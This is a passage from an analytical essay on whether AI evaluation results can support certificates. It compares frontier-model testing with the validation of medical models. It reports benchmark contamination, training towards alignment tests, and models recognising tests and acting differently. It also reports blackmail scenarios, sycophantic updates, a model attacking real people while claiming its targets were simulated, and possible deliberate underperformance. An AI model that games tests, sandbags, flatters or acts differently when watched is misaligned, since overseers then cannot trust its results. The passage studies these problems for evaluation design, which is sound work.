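Two pipelines are enough to refute a claim that the score will be the same whoever builds the test, but not to predict the score in a third. With two sites, Higgins and colleagues' formula has no degrees of freedom left, so it gives no prediction interval. With three, the multiplier that sets the interval's width is 12.7. If a third institute had scored Model B halfway between the first two, the interval for a fourth would have covered every score from 0 to 100 percent. Testing more models in the same two pipelines would not help, because there would still be only two pipelines.

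More pipelines would eventually give a usable range, but only for evaluators' pipelines. A new hospital's equipment and habits affect its patients, whereas nobody does their daily work in either institute's test environment. A certificate about daily use would therefore need sites where people use the system for their work.

### Drawing sites from a defined population

A predicted range for performance at the next site is most convincing when the tested sites are a random sample from a population that includes that site. Medical researchers seldom sample sites this way. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* notes that most external validations use data that are convenient or easy to collect locally.

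AI evaluators also rely on whoever is available. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR cold-emailed software maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, and recruited four to review code by AI agents. The four covered 3 of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and 95 of its 500 tasks. METR found that agents' pass rates on these tasks were similar to those on the full benchmark, which suggests that the tasks were of ordinary difficulty. The similar pass rates don't show whether maintainers who answer cold emails are stricter than those who don't.

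Suppose a developer wants a certificate for a customer-support agent. The certifying body would first define the population, perhaps all companies that use a named configuration to answer at least 1,000 customers a month in English. It would then need a complete list of these companies. The developer has records of its direct customers, but cloud companies that resell the model may hold the rest. The certifying body, not the developer, would then draw 40 companies at random from the list.

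If only 20 agreed to take part, the certifying body would have to report the refusals and compare the companies that refused with those that agreed, since companies with embarrassing results have a reason to refuse. At each of the 20, it could draw 100 recent conversations at random and have people mark them. At 15 minutes each, marking all 2,000 conversations would take 500 hours. That is a lot of work but not an unusual amount, as 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2. The certifying body could then use the 20 separate results to calculate a prediction interval for another company on the list.

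None of this is possible before a system has customers, but evaluators can define a population of test conditions until then. Zhang and colleagues recommend either using one disclosed scaffold for every model or varying scaffolds systematically. Evaluators could easily vary other conditions in the same way. Four scaffolds, five ways of wording the instructions and three compute limits make 60 combinations, and an evaluator could test 20 chosen at random. The resulting interval would cover the other 40, but not a scaffold missing from the list. It would also weight each combination equally, even if most customers used only two or three.

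The fourth premise therefore holds only if the certificate lists what varied between its sites. Developers can already obtain evidence about other tasks, scaffolds and languages before release. Evidence about other organisations, which is closest to what a second hospital provides, generally becomes available only once the system is in use.

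## Keeping the test independent of the system being tested

Until a system has customers, a certifying body can rely only on results from test environments. Those results are useful only if the test is independent of the system being tested, which is the argument's fifth premise. A diagnostic model's training data normally contains nothing from a hospital that took no part in development, and a program that reads electrocardiograms cannot distinguish a study from routine use. A frontier model, however, has been trained on a large part of the public internet, including benchmarks, and its developer knows what the popular tests look like. The model can also often detect that it is being tested.

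### Test answers in the training data

Contamination means that test material has entered a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of new programming tasks but has memorised the answers to 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks. It will solve those 100 and 240 of the other 400, for a score of 68 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, about 64 to 72 percent, excludes the true figure of 60 percent, and repeating the test will not correct the error.

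SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that OpenAI published in 2024, shows how contamination happens. A model is given an issue and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes tests it cannot see. But the issues come from public projects, so the original fixes are public too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asks other developers to stop too.

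OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its reasoning anyway and dated it to around Django 4.1 or 4.2.

The company then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each one. All three models reproduced the original fix or the exact details of the description for some tasks, and in one case Gemini did so when given only the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers, another model checked the worst cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

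Faults in the benchmark made remembering the original fixes more valuable. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. OpenAI concluded that 82 of them (59.4 percent) had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a model that remembers the original fix passes but a correct fix that uses another name fails. If none of the 82 could be solved without remembering the fix, the highest possible score without doing so would be 83.6 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent.

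OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination adds, and a model that has memorised a few tasks may still have got most of its score without relying on memory. But the score does not show how much of it comes from memorisation, which is enough reason not to base a certificate on it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of independently run results, is now labelled "Flawed".

Benchmark creators can protect new tests with passwords or with a canary string, a unique line of text that lets AI developers find the test and remove it from their training data. These measures help keep copies of the test out of training data, but not other text that reveals the answers. GPT-5.2 seems to have learned about "edit_only" from Django's release notes, which a developer has good reason to keep. OpenAI therefore favours tests that experts write privately, although these cost more.

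### Training for the kind of test

A developer can also raise a score without any test item entering the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied staged scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as blackmailing an engineer. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the scenarios, so contamination cannot explain the results.

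The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios, collected responses in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. They also tried very different training data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often the model then misbehaved, averaged over three tests.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
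|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, model declines | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, model declines and reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on scenarios similar to the test cut misbehaviour on it from 22 to 1 percent, but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover other situations. This is like a drug that lowers the reading on a blood test for clots without dissolving any. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. The model trained on advice also did best on the audits, although its training data looked much less like the tests.

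Anthropic had already seen something similar in a released model. It had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models differ in other ways too.

A misbehaviour rate of 1 percent can come from a safer model or from one trained for the test. To tell which, a certifying body would have to know what the developer trained on, and would need tests of a kind that the developer had not trained for. Even those tests stop being independent once the developer uses them to choose between versions. Suppose a team audits 20 equally good versions of a model, and the audit scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring version will on average score about 3.7 points above its true level.

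### Systems that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues studied how easily a model can tell tests from real use. They ran GPT-5.2 in both settings, then showed the full record to another copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the record came from a test. Separate monitors searched the first copy's reasoning for signs that it thought it was in an alignment test, and for thoughts about how its overseers would watch or grade it.

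| Source of the record | Second copy calls it a test | First copy's reasoning mentions an alignment test | First copy reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Private coding test | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The private coding test was almost as easy to identify as the others, so keeping a test private does not stop a model from recognising it. The second copy seems to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". However, it had the whole record and was asked directly. The figures for the first copy's reasoning are a better guide to what GPT-5.2 notices unprompted.

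Newer models do not always voice more suspicion that they are being tested. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, found voiced suspicion in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. But a model may recognise a test without saying so in its output. Anthropic therefore also looks for signs of recognition in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. These methods may still miss cases, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

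British government testers have similar concerns. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. Chinese models are also becoming harder to test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

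### Which way recognition pushes a score

Some experiments have found that models behave better when they recognise a test, as one would expect. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

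Recognising that it is being tested can also make a system look worse. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one, and success rates moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was right or wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may push past a restriction it would normally respect.

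A certifying body therefore cannot subtract a standard number of points for recognition. It has to measure the effect for the system in question. According to cheema, the Mythos 5.2 card does not do this, because it shows that awareness often mattered, but not whether it made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

A model may also mistake reality for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who were not involved. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important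 evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A failure in a test shows that the system can behave that way, but the results from the six models suggest that the failure rate may not match the rate in use.

### Why more test environments do not help

In medicine, the usual response to a doubtful result is to test at more hospitals. The equivalent can fail for an AI system that recognises when it is being tested. Suppose an agent leaks private data in 10 percent of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 99 percent of test runs and mistakes 5 percent of real tasks for tests, its leak rate is 0.1 percent in tests and 9.5 percent in use.

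If evaluators build 20 test environments and run the agent 1,000 times in each, they will see about one leak per environment. If the rates differ between environments only by chance, Higgins and colleagues' formula gives a prediction interval for the leak rate of roughly 0.05 to 0.15 percent. The leak rate in use is more than 60 times the upper limit. Testing in 100 environments would narrow the interval, but it would still be centred on the wrong rate.

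The calculation fails because it estimates results at untested sites from the differences between tested ones, and the agent's recognition that it is being tested affects all the tested sites in the same way. The interval is a fair forecast for another test that the agent recognises. It does not cover real use, which is not exchangeable with the tested sites because evaluators have reason to expect a different result there. A diagnostic model that relies on chest tubes to find collapsed lungs can pass at every hospital for a similar reason.

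### Tests that resemble ordinary use

Evaluators need at least some tests that the system cannot distinguish from real work. OpenAI's simulated deployments, in which a new model continues real conversations, come close to this. In the experiment with GPT-5.2, a second copy of the model classified 5.12 percent of the simulated records and 5.38 percent of the real conversations as tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and outside services that change. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that evaluators want to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the agent's tool responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with the company's coding agent. To make the responses more realistic, they gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past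 tool responses and read-only access to network services.

They then showed a second model one real and one simulated ending and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one in 11.6 percent of cases when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5 percent when it had all of them, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. A future model may notice differences that this one missed, so evaluators would have to repeat the check. The simulation also covers only situations that earlier users created. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which testers search for failures.

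### NIST's closed test programme

The US government has begun to tackle contamination by keeping test data away from developers. In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which runs volunteered models on datasets nobody else can see. Each organisation that contributes a dataset also supplies a useful task for it, and NIST scores all the models on the same measures. NIST treats both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

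The three initial tasks all involve image analysis by models that process both pictures and text. They cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in public-safety video. NIST (2026) says it will add more tasks over time.

The road map from NIST (2026) has four phases. NIST will start with a very limited number of additional tests and models while it works out its procedures, then broaden the range of tasks, then accept large numbers of tests and models, and finally keep growing as needs change. It hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. It will publish each model's name and scores with a measure of uncertainty. At launch it had results from only one model, so it could not compare models, and the evaluation period was due to begin in August.

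NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* warns readers not to expect systems to score similarly on new data and tasks. It adds that with many more datasets, "some generalization of results might be possible in some circumstances". Three image tasks are far too few, and too different from one another, to predict performance on a fourth.

Keeping test data closed also does less to prevent training towards a test. NIST plans to publish a specification for each task, and a developer could use it to build similar practice material without seeing the data. A developer that submits many versions and keeps the one with the highest score would again benefit from luck. It matters less here if a model detects that it is being tested, since detecting the test doesn't give it the ability to label images. However, a model that has the ability could hide it by deliberately answering badly.

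### Sending the model to the data

AITE brings data and models together in one place. Hospitals often cannot share patients' records this way, so MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical AI, sends the model to them. A committee defines the task, data preparation and scoring. Each hospital runs the packaged model on its own computers and, if it agrees, returns only the scores. This approach, called federated evaluation, protects privacy and gives a separate result for each hospital, which a prediction interval requires.

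Frontier developers have much more to lose from sending out their models, because a thief who obtained a copy could run it without safeguards. Few hospitals also own computers large enough for the biggest models. Evaluators therefore usually send their questions to the developer's servers. The developer could record the questions and use them in training, so a test may no longer be secret after its first use.

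Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. This keeps a private test out of the next model's training data if the company complies, but an evaluator cannot see the company's servers to check. The rule also does not prevent a model from recognising a test. With a neutral host such as NIST, the evaluator does not have to trust the developer with the data, but both must trust the host.

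### The price of secrecy

Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking it. OpenAI could expose the faults in SWE-bench Verified because anyone can read the tasks, and readers can check its examples for themselves. Three experts had reviewed each task before publication in 2024, and they still missed at least 82 faulty ones. There is no reason to think that people who write secret tests make fewer mistakes, and a developer that receives a low score on a secret test cannot show that the marking was wrong.

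A certifying body could reduce the problem by releasing a random part of each test after use and replacing it. If 82 of 500 tasks were faulty, a random 50 would contain about eight of them on average, and the chance of drawing none is less than one in 10,000, so outside reviewers would almost certainly have faulty tasks to find. The body would have to write 50 new tasks to replace those released. An independent reviewer could also inspect the unreleased tasks under a confidentiality agreement.

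The fifth premise can hold for a claim about ability if there are such checks and a record of what the developer trained on. A claim that a system behaves safely also needs tests that the system cannot distinguish from ordinary use, and so far the best of these depend on conversation data that only the developer has.

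## Systems that change after they have been tested

A test result applies only to the system that was tested, even if that system could not recognise the test. The argument's sixth premise is that people then use that same system, but a developer can change a system at any time without changing its name.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

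OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Evaluations on fixed datasets generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' favourable reactions. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases specifically measured sycophancy.

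The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One of the changes rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

A certificate issued for "GPT-4o" in March 2025 would have been wrong about the model's behaviour after the April update, though the name had not changed. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, about one every ten weeks. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle.

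### Seven kinds of change

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are only one of the things that can change.

| What changes | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The GPT-4o update | Developer |
| System prompt (standing instructions) | OpenAI's Sunday-night edit, made to limit the damage quickly | Developer or deploying company |
| Safeguards | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, one model with different safeguards | Developer or deploying company |
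| Tools or scaffold | ChatGPT's memory of a user, which sometimes made the sycophancy worse | Developer, deploying company or user |
| Computing per answer | Reasoning modes that can be on or off | Developer, deploying company or user |
| Serving software | Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025 | Developer or cloud company |
| Uses | The growth of personal advice in ChatGPT | Users |

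Only the developer can change the weights of a model it keeps on its own servers, but it does not control everything else in the table. For example, a cloud company can alter the serving software without telling anyone.

Each kind of change undermines different results. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, share one underlying model, but Fable 5.2 has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. A score on history questions should carry over from one to the other, because such questions are unlikely to trigger the safeguards. A measurement of how much the system helps an attacker would not carry over in either direction.

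Extra computing can raise a score without any change to the model. If a system solves 40 percent of a set of problems on each attempt, and can reliably recognise a correct solution, three independent attempts will solve 78 percent. Actual gains are harder to measure. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that a model with reasoning switched off keeps about 90 percent of its performance on a coding benchmark, but they compared scores from two different Claude models, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The effect of a new scaffold also varies, as the comparison on SWE-Bench Pro V2 showed.

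The last row involves no change to the software. OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery about a plan to stop taking medication could do far more harm than flattery about a poem, so the same tendency to flatter became more dangerous as people found new uses for the product.

### A fixed model and changing patients

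Researchers who study medical prediction models usually face the opposite problem, in which the model stays the same and the patients change. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* says that every such model has an expiry date, which is usually unstated. For example, researchers used data on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 to develop models that predict sudden kidney injury during a hospital stay, then applied the models to patients admitted up to 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75 but, as with EuroSCORE, the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Patients had become older, more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, and the rate of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7 to 6.2 percent.

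Using a model can also make its predictions wrong. If doctors act on its warnings and save some of the patients it flagged, fewer of them die than the model predicted. The predictions then look too high, although they may have been accurate for patients who received no extra care.

In both cases researchers can still run the old formula on new patients, measure the error and correct it. With a frontier system, the software and the users can change in the same week. If complaints double after an update, either the model has become worse or people have started asking it harder questions. An evaluator could tell which by putting the same questions to both versions, but only if the developer still offers the old one.

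### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Some medical devices change after approval because their manufacturers retrain them on new data. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains the three parts a plan should contain, and the 2025 version that replaced it keeps all three.

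In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also asks how often updates will come, whether the software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a change fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

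The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of all the changes. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update suggests that its process failed to assess the cumulative effect properly.

The FDA gives invented examples of changes that fall inside and outside a plan.

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
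| Intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on new smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software directly to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition, tested as planned | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

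The ventilator example shows that the manufacturer must test even a planned change in the way it promised. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission. A device that departs from its plan generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", so it is illegal to sell across state lines and the FDA can seize it.

### When the developer cannot describe the next version

A change control plan depends on the manufacturer knowing what it is trying to change. In the intensive-care example, the manufacturer set out to improve sensitivity and noticed afterwards that the retrained model could also predict instability. Training a frontier model normally produces unplanned abilities, so the developer can describe the data and methods it will use but cannot list everything the new model will be able to do.

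The monitor's new ability also matters to the FDA because the manufacturer wants to advertise it. Most frontier systems have no comparable list of approved uses, so people can use a new ability whether or not the developer has mentioned it. A plan for such a system would have to cover every important ability that testers find, including those the developer does not advertise.

Some changes can still be listed in advance. A developer could specify the permitted edits to the system prompt, the maximum compute per answer, the cloud companies that may serve the model, and the tools it may use. The FDA's approach would work for these changes with little alteration.

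New weights are harder to handle, but most of the modification protocol still applies. Before training begins, the developer can name the results that must not get worse and set the tests, the pass marks and the versions to compare. It can also plan how to return to an earlier version. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider criteria for doing so, and OpenAI could undo its update in about a day because it still had the previous version.

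Such a protocol protects only against problems that someone has thought to measure. If OpenAI had written one in early 2025 from the evaluations it was then using, the sycophantic update might well have passed. The developer would therefore also need open-ended testing by people looking for anything unusual, and a rule that their doubts can delay a release. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and said it would block launches based on such judgements even when the numbers looked good.

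### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's code of practice lets developers rely partly on comparison with an earlier model. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, developers make the comparison separately for each systemic risk (a large-scale risk such as help with a biological attack). The earlier model must qualify as a "safe reference model". To qualify, it must either have been on the market already when the chapter came out in July 2025, or the developer must have completed the full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and given the EU's AI Office its Model Report. In both cases, the developer must also know enough about the earlier model and have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable.

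The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. These are quick tests, but they must be state of the art.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds for thinking the risk higher.

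Developers may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. They must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in what they know about the reference model.

If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to arrange independent external evaluations of that risk before release, or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. The developer may also be exempt from publishing a summary of its Model Report. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped.

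The conditions do not expressly prevent a model that qualified by comparison from becoming the reference for the next one. Small increases, each negligible by itself, could then add up to a large one. To guard against this, the FDA's guidance calls for comparing every new version with the original as well as the latest.

Developers must also update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

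- one of the conditions that the developer said would invalidate its case has occurred;
- the model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing per answer;
- people use the model differently, or companies have built it into different systems;
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred;
- new findings have undermined the external validity of the evaluations, or evaluation methods have greatly improved.

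If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it also reports every six months. It can skip a report if nothing has changed, if a more capable model will replace the current one within a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every risk. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as a date or an amount of training.

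These triggers include nearly every kind of change in the earlier table, but the developer decides whether a change is material. OpenAI expected its April update to be subtle. A developer that made the same misjudgement under the code would see no need for a new assessment. However, the code also requires developers to monitor their models after release.

### From equal scores to equal risk

The second condition is easiest to defend when the new model is clearly weaker. If a small, cheap model from the same developer scores 20 points lower than the reference on every test of biological knowledge, it is unlikely to give a terrorist more help, and requiring the full set of external evaluations would waste evaluators' time. This inference is much less reliable when the scores are close.

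Chance alone makes a strict reading unworkable. If two models are equally capable, each is about equally likely to score higher on any given benchmark. The probability that the new model does not score higher on any of ten benchmarks is about one in 1,000. Most equally capable models could therefore qualify only through the "negligible margin of error", which the code does not quantify.

If two models each answer about 90 percent of 200 questions correctly, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 6 percentage points. A developer that called any difference within that margin negligible could overlook a real gain of several points. It could also widen the margin by asking fewer questions.

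Even a 2-point gain on a light benchmark, if real, can mean a much larger gain on a long task. Suppose the benchmark tests single steps and a harmful project needs 20 steps in a row. A model that completes each step 95 percent of the time will finish the project 36 percent of the time. Raising the rate per step to 97 percent raises the rate for the whole project to 54 percent.

The two models may also differ in something the benchmark does not measure. The April version of GPT-4o looked good on OpenAI's fixed evaluations but behaved worse. The code's third condition requires developers to consider differences in tendencies and safeguards, but only those they know about or have reasonable grounds to suspect.

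### What retesting costs

To show that a new version is not worse, a developer has to choose a margin and collect enough results to rule out a loss larger than that margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test, and the FDA's intensive-care example uses one. An equivalence test also rules out a gain larger than the margin.

Suppose the old version completes 90 percent of tasks and the developer wants to show that the new one is at most 2 points worse. If the two versions are in fact equally good and attempt separate sets of tasks, the number needed is:

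tasks per version = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.02²

This comes to about 2,800 tasks per version. The 1.645 gives a version that is exactly 2 points worse at most a 5 percent chance of passing, and the 0.84 gives an equally good version an 80 percent chance. A margin of 5 points would require only about 450 tasks per version, and a margin of 1 point about 11,100. At 15 minutes each, marking 2,800 tasks by hand takes 700 hours.

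Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because the calculation then depends on how often their results differ. Two versions with 90 percent success rates would differ on 18 percent of tasks if their results were unrelated. If they differ on only 6 percent, about 930 tasks are enough. The reduction is smaller for a system whose results vary a lot between attempts, since even two runs of the same version would often differ.

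Repeated updates make it more likely that an equally good version will fail at least once and that a worse one will pass. An equally good version fails one test in five, so a developer that tests five such versions has a 67 percent chance of at least one failure. If each of five updates lowers the success rate by 2 points and still passes, the rate falls from 90 to 80 percent. If a developer instead tries 20 candidates that are all 2 points worse and tests each on fresh tasks, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes.

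Ruling out rare failures requires far more trials. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000. Even a system with a failure rate of 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the limit, has a 45 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials and so not passing the test.

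A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can still be too high for a popular product. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the withdrawn update. If each had one conversation a week, that rate would produce 50,000 failures a week.

A certifying body could not practically repeat every test after every edit to a system prompt. It would have to choose tests to suit each change, such as misuse tests after a change to safeguards and a broad set of tests after the weights change. OpenAI's experience suggests running at least a small but broad set after every change, because the company's own changes interacted in ways it had not expected.

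### How far published evaluations trail current models

Independent researchers publish many evaluations that a certifying body might use instead of running its own, but these are often out of date. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that evaluated named language models. They used Epoch AI's index of overall capability to compare the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

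The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was widening by about 4 points a year. It does not include the further delay between testing and publication.

The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not say when the tests took place. For these papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report the date may be more careful to use recent models, so this smaller figure may not apply to the other papers. By both estimates, the typical paper tested models that were behind the frontier.

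Only 18.4 percent of the papers available in full text reported the date of testing. Omitting it is a serious problem when a product changes but keeps the same name, because a reader who finds an undated score for "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" cannot tell which of several versions produced it. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2 percent reported whether that mode was on.

The delay has grown in medicine too. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, examined 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026. The time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication rose from about 4 months to about 18. Researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only 56 percent of the ageing that would have occurred if they had kept using the same ones.

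Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, tested models typically about 14 months older than those in other studies, and 62 percent of the trials tested a discontinued model family. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this to the choice of models, not to the time that trials take. Among studies of models still under development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a result can still be correct for the model tested even after that model has fallen behind the frontier. But a certificate for a current system would usually have to rest on tests run on that system before or soon after its release.

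### Expiry by date, by change or by performance

A certificate for a changing system needs a rule for when it expires. It could expire on a fixed date, when the system's configuration changes, or when monitoring shows that performance has fallen below a limit. The table applies each rule to four situations.

| Situation | Fixed date, six months after issue | Any declared change | Monitored performance |
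|---|---|---|---|
| The GPT-4o update | Stays valid | Expires, if the developer declares the update | Expires, if the monitor measures sycophancy |
| An unnoticed fault in the serving software | Stays valid | Stays valid | Expires, if a measured result falls far enough |
| Users start asking for personal advice | Stays valid until renewal | Stays valid | Expires, if the monitor checks those conversations |
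| No change in the system or its use | Expires anyway | Stays valid | Stays valid, apart from false alarms |

A fixed date is the easiest rule to apply and works reasonably well for slow drift like that found in the kidney models, but it would have been useless against an update that lasted less than a week.

Expiry by change corresponds most closely to the sixth premise, because the certificate covers only the configuration that was tested. But a certificate that expires with every change may last only days, and limiting the rule to material changes requires someone to decide which changes are material. The rule can also discourage repairs. OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to the system prompt was an attempt to reduce harm, and a developer whose certificate lapsed with every edit would have a reason to delay such a fix.

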